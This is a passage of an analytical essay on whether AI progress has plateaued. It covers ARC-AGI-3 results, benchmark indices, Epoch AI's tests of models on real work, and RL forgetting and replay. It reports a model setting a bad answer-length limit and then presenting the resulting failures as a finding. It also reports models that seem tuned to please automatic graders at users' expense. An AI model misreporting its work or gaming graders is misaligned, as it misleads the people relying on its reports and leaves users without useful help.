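The average for the other environments rose in eight of the ten runs. Of the 40 individual scores, 28 rose and 12 fell. The largest drop was in the larger model's shopping score, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world. The same training raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the two tasks do not always conflict.

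Training in one environment raised scores there by an average of 46 points and scores in the others by about three. If training only moved ability from one task to another, the other scores should have fallen sharply. Still, the gains elsewhere were small. Learning to shop online taught the models almost nothing about crafting or searching, which is what Epoch AI's contingent world would look like on a small scale. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments one after another and report that the models forgot little of what they had learned in the earlier ones.

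### Scores on a test of unfamiliar games

If progress has levelled off, scores should stop rising from one frontier model to the next, particularly on tests that developers can't easily prepare models for. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to be such a test. The model has to play a simple turn-based game without being told the rules or the goal, and has to learn both by trying things out. People can solve every game in the set.

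The foundation tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses an adapter for the developer's own service, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier models at launch | March 2026 | below 1% | – |
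| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores and reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The model did this by writing out each game's rules in its own compact notation and using them to plan. Faisal (2026) reports the later perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Mowshowitz gives the figure for Fable 5.2.

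GPT-6 Astra had the same weights for both scores, so training does not explain the 37-point gap between them. The model could solve nearly all the games but did much worse when it had to rely on its notes. Someone who saw only the standard score could easily have mistaken the shortfall for a limit on what the model had learned. The score also depended on the amount of reasoning. In the standard set-up, the model scored 38.6% at its medium setting and 62.7% at its maximum. The maximum setting cost less overall ($26,000 against $48,000) because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

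ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, also has an annual contest for systems that can run offline. According to Faisal, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The contest is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because entries are only expected to solve puzzles.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that multiple reports suggest the model is "a genuine advance". He doubts that success on ARC-AGI shows general intelligence, and expects such models to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work.

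A defender of the plateau argument could accept all of these results and say that the models got worse at something else. An index of many benchmarks is more useful for checking this than any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, compared with 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

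The overall rise in benchmark scores is hard to reconcile with a fixed total of ability, unless all the losses were in abilities the benchmarks don't measure. Astra's software engineering results are weaker than those of another company's model, which doesn't prove that OpenAI sacrificed programming ability to improve mathematics. The difference may only reflect what each company worked on most.

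### Where higher scores did not mean better work

Losses outside the benchmarks are a real possibility, and Epoch AI has tested for something close to them. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model.

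In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, produced a chart too crowded to read. Hong and colleagues caution that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first. Every output would have needed revision. But Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

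Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar index scores can differ this much because the general factor accounts for only about half of the variation even among benchmarks, and everyday office work differs from most benchmarks.

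If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model made no progress on this work in a month, while Anthropic's gained 17 points. OpenAI's result looks like a plateau, but Anthropic's gain shows that the cause was not a limit on language models in general.

Users noticed something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI needed to do more to make the new models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritize this, much as he had with GPT-5.2's prose. If models learn to get high grades at the expense of helping users, more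 training of the same kind will raise scores without making the models more useful, and the remedy would be a better reward.

The unevenness is sometimes unexpected. The research firm SemiAnalysis and 14 specialist partners built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, one of the subjects OpenAI had concentrated on in GPT-5.2. The model scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who quotes those figures, still finds the model misaligned in his own use and concludes that the alignment tests need much improvement.

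Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, describes AI's abilities as "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there by that definition but still falls well behind people in important areas. He finds these gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Jaggedness is compatible with rapid progress, because a model can be far ahead of its predecessor everywhere and still be much better at some things than at others.

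### How reinforcement learning can undo its own gains

A narrower claim is that a model's score can stop rising during RL even though the model is still learning, if it keeps losing old solutions as it finds new ones. Earlier sections described this kind of forgetting when developers switch from one subject to another. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that it also happens when the set of training problems never changes. They call it endogenous because the training process causes it.

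Because GRPO compares each answer with the average for the same prompt, a prompt teaches the model something only if some of its sampled answers are right and others wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is over 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but less than 8% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. As the model improves, problems it has mastered mostly stop contributing to the updates, and problems that used to be too hard start to contribute. The problems that train the model therefore keep changing, even though the developer draws prompts evenly from a fixed set. Updates for the current problems can then make the model worse at the ones that have dropped out.

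If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the problem provides a training signal again and the model can relearn it. But if $p$ falls close to zero, the model writes almost no right answers for RL to reinforce, and it may lose the solution permanently.

Like Harmon, Shen and colleagues follow each problem separately, but they also record the best success rate the model has reached on it so far. The rise from the starting rate to that best is the attained gain, and the drop from the best to the current rate is the unrecovered loss. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 90% and then to 60%, the attained gain is 70 points, the unrecovered loss is 30, and the net improvement is 40. Averaged over all problems,

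$$\text{net improvement}=\text{attained gain}-\text{unrecovered loss}.$$

Picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates both terms, so the figures are more reliable for comparing two runs than as absolute amounts.

To check that the order of the problems caused the forgetting, the researchers tested its effect without RL. They saved the successful answers from a GRPO run and used them for SFT with the same settings, once in the order the model had produced them and once shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, the original order gave a loss of 12.4 points and a final accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% when shuffled. Models trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual problems during training but kept less of what they learned. In a further test, the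 training signal still included the problems that the model was solving every time. Similar forgetting occurred, so the loss of those problems from the signal can't be the only cause.

A developer can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't written yet, but can store old ones. In RL with replay, each update also makes some stored correct answers more probable. The method favours problems the model has recently found hard, and leaves a gap before reusing a problem. The next table compares ordinary RL with RL with replay, and its last column shows the unrecovered loss in points.

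| Model and task | Method | Right on one try | Right at least once in 64 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | RL | 34.4% | 68.8% | 17.5 |
| | with replay | 41.3% | 75.5% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | RL | 19.7% | 42.7% | 7.7 |
| | with replay | 19.9% | 57.8% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | RL | 60.5% | 69.8% | 9.1 |
| | with replay | 59.6% | 77.9% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, letter arithmetic | RL | 31.8% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
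| | with replay | 58.6% | 59.4% | 1.7 |

With ordinary RL, the Qwen3 model's gain in mathematics peaked at 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end. With replay, the gain peaked lower, at 22.1 points, but the model lost only 4.5 of them and finished almost seven points higher than with ordinary RL.

Training on letter arithmetic, in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit, produced an actual plateau. With ordinary RL, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps. It no longer solved puzzles it had once solved occasionally, and the share of training puzzles with mixed results fell rapidly to zero. Its score was the same for one try as for 64, so it solved each puzzle either every time or never. Replay brought back some of the lost solutions and nearly doubled the final accuracy, which shows that the plateau was not the model's limit.

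Part of the improvement may come from extra training, because both runs had the same number of updates and each replay update also used stored answers. But two alternatives that don't store answers did less well. A KL penalty can protect only what the model could do before RL, and it holds back useful changes. It preserved most of the range of solutions in programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly everything in 64 tries, but worked less well in mathematics. Estimating the average reward from a longer history of answers improved first-try accuracy in programming, but the model still forgot more than it did with replay. Replay also kept training stable in mathematics at learning rates that made ordinary RL collapse.

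### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

The two accuracy columns in the table measure different things, and the difference is at the centre of a dispute about RL. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent tries, known as pass@$k$, is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model might solve one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. Its average success rate is 27.5% with a single try and about 98% with 64 tries. If RL then makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its single-try average rises to 50%, but its 64-try average falls to 50%. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

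According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL raised accuracy on single answers, but that with many tries the trained models did no better than the base models and sometimes did worse. On this view, RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, which would limit what RL can add. Lambert has argued for a similar "elicitation" view.

Shen and colleagues' experiments support the finding for some tasks and contradict it for others. Ordinary RL reduced the number of mathematics and programming problems their models could solve in 64 tries, but increased the number they could solve in letter arithmetic and in logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Before RL, Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 6.5% of the logic puzzles on one try. Afterwards it solved 93.4% on one try and 98.0% within 64. RL can evidently widen the range of problems a model can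 solve, at least with a limited number of tries. It may do so more readily when the starting model is weak, though two kinds of puzzle are not enough to establish that.

Replay also increased the share of problems that the models could solve within 64 tries, by 2 to 28 points across all eight combinations of model and task, usually without lowering first-try accuracy. Much of the narrowing in mathematics and programming was therefore avoidable forgetting, and models did not have to lose rare solutions to become more reliable.

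These models have at most eight billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues say larger ones still need testing. Frontier developers run RL for much longer, which gives forgetting more time to build up. But they can also sample more answers to each problem, and they may already be storing the successful ones.
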